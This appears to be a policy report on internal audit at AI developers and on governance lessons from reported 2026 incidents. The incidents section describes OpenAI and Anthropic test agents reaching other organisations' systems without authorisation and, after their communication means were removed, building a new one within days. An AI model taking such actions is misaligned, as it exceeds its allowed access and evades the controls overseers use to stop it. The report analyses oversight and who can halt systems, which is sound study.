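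They favour a mixed team, led by a chief audit executive inside the company who would report to the board and bring in outside specialists when necessary. The permanent staff could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would see only what their assignment required. Outsourcing the whole function would make it somewhat more independent but require the company to share more secrets, while relying entirely on employees would raise more doubt about their independence.

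How often audits take place would depend on what they cover. The options range from annual cycles to continuous checks, with extra reviews after a sudden change. Annual reviews might be enough for committees and decision rights. But major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to figures the paper cites, so an auditor who tested safeguards once a year could miss two or three releases.

Auditors would need more than the organisation chart. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: policies, descriptions of procedures, evidence of daily operations such as interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. Access to technical material makes the audit more reliable but adds another way for information to leak. The company could reduce that risk with time-limited access or a secure room from which auditors cannot remove files.

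The $2 billion developer could begin by auditing governance, which the paper rates as the cheapest and least disruptive subject to audit. Its new chief audit executive might examine the spring 2026 release to find out who saw the test results, who objected, and who approved the launch. Most of this work would not require rare technical skills. If she found that the approval came before the tests had finished, the board could correct the problem long before the Illinois auditor arrived.

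The proposal has not been tested, so its benefits remain uncertain. The paper also relays concerns from Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI developers in 2024. These are that audits could slow releases and can require scarce expertise, and that independence is hard to maintain in a fast-moving, founder-run company. A chief audit executive who reports to the board gains little protection if the founder chooses the directors. The mixed team helps with expertise but does not solve the problem of independence.

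### What the 2026 incidents reveal about governance

No official inquiry appears to have concluded that governance failures caused the 2026 incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems. California's lawsuit comes closest, blaming OpenAI's culture and lack of oversight, but no court has ruled on those allegations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief about the OpenAI incident on 21 September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the brief, reporting that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then removed the agents' means of communication, but the agents created a new one within days of the tests restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this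 incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

These facts are consistent with a governance failure but do not establish one. Perhaps nobody had the job of connecting the warnings and taking them to someone who could stop the tests. But a diligent risk officer might have seen the same traffic in May and misunderstood it too. The reported emails from OpenAI employees raising cybersecurity concerns make the first explanation more likely, but they don't show that acting on those concerns would have prevented the attack.

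After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four. It had apparently missed them until the disclosure prompted it to look. This suggests a weakness in monitoring, which is a governance responsibility as well as a technical one. However, the tests ran in an outside company's environment, and it may have been unclear who was responsible for monitoring them.

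Anthropic and OpenAI had two of the three highest governance scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Their incidents are a reason not to treat a well-documented structure as proof of control. The incidents don't show that the structures were useless, because both companies run many risky tests and disclosed what they found. A developer with worse governance might have had similar incidents without noticing or disclosing them.

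Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations delegate control step by step until nobody can say no. They want each developer to publish who can stop a system, when that power took effect, figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has used or tested the stop. They write about institutions and do not investigate the incidents, but their questions would help an investigator. At OpenAI, it would be most useful to establish who learned of the unauthorised traffic in May and whether that person had the authority to halt the tests.
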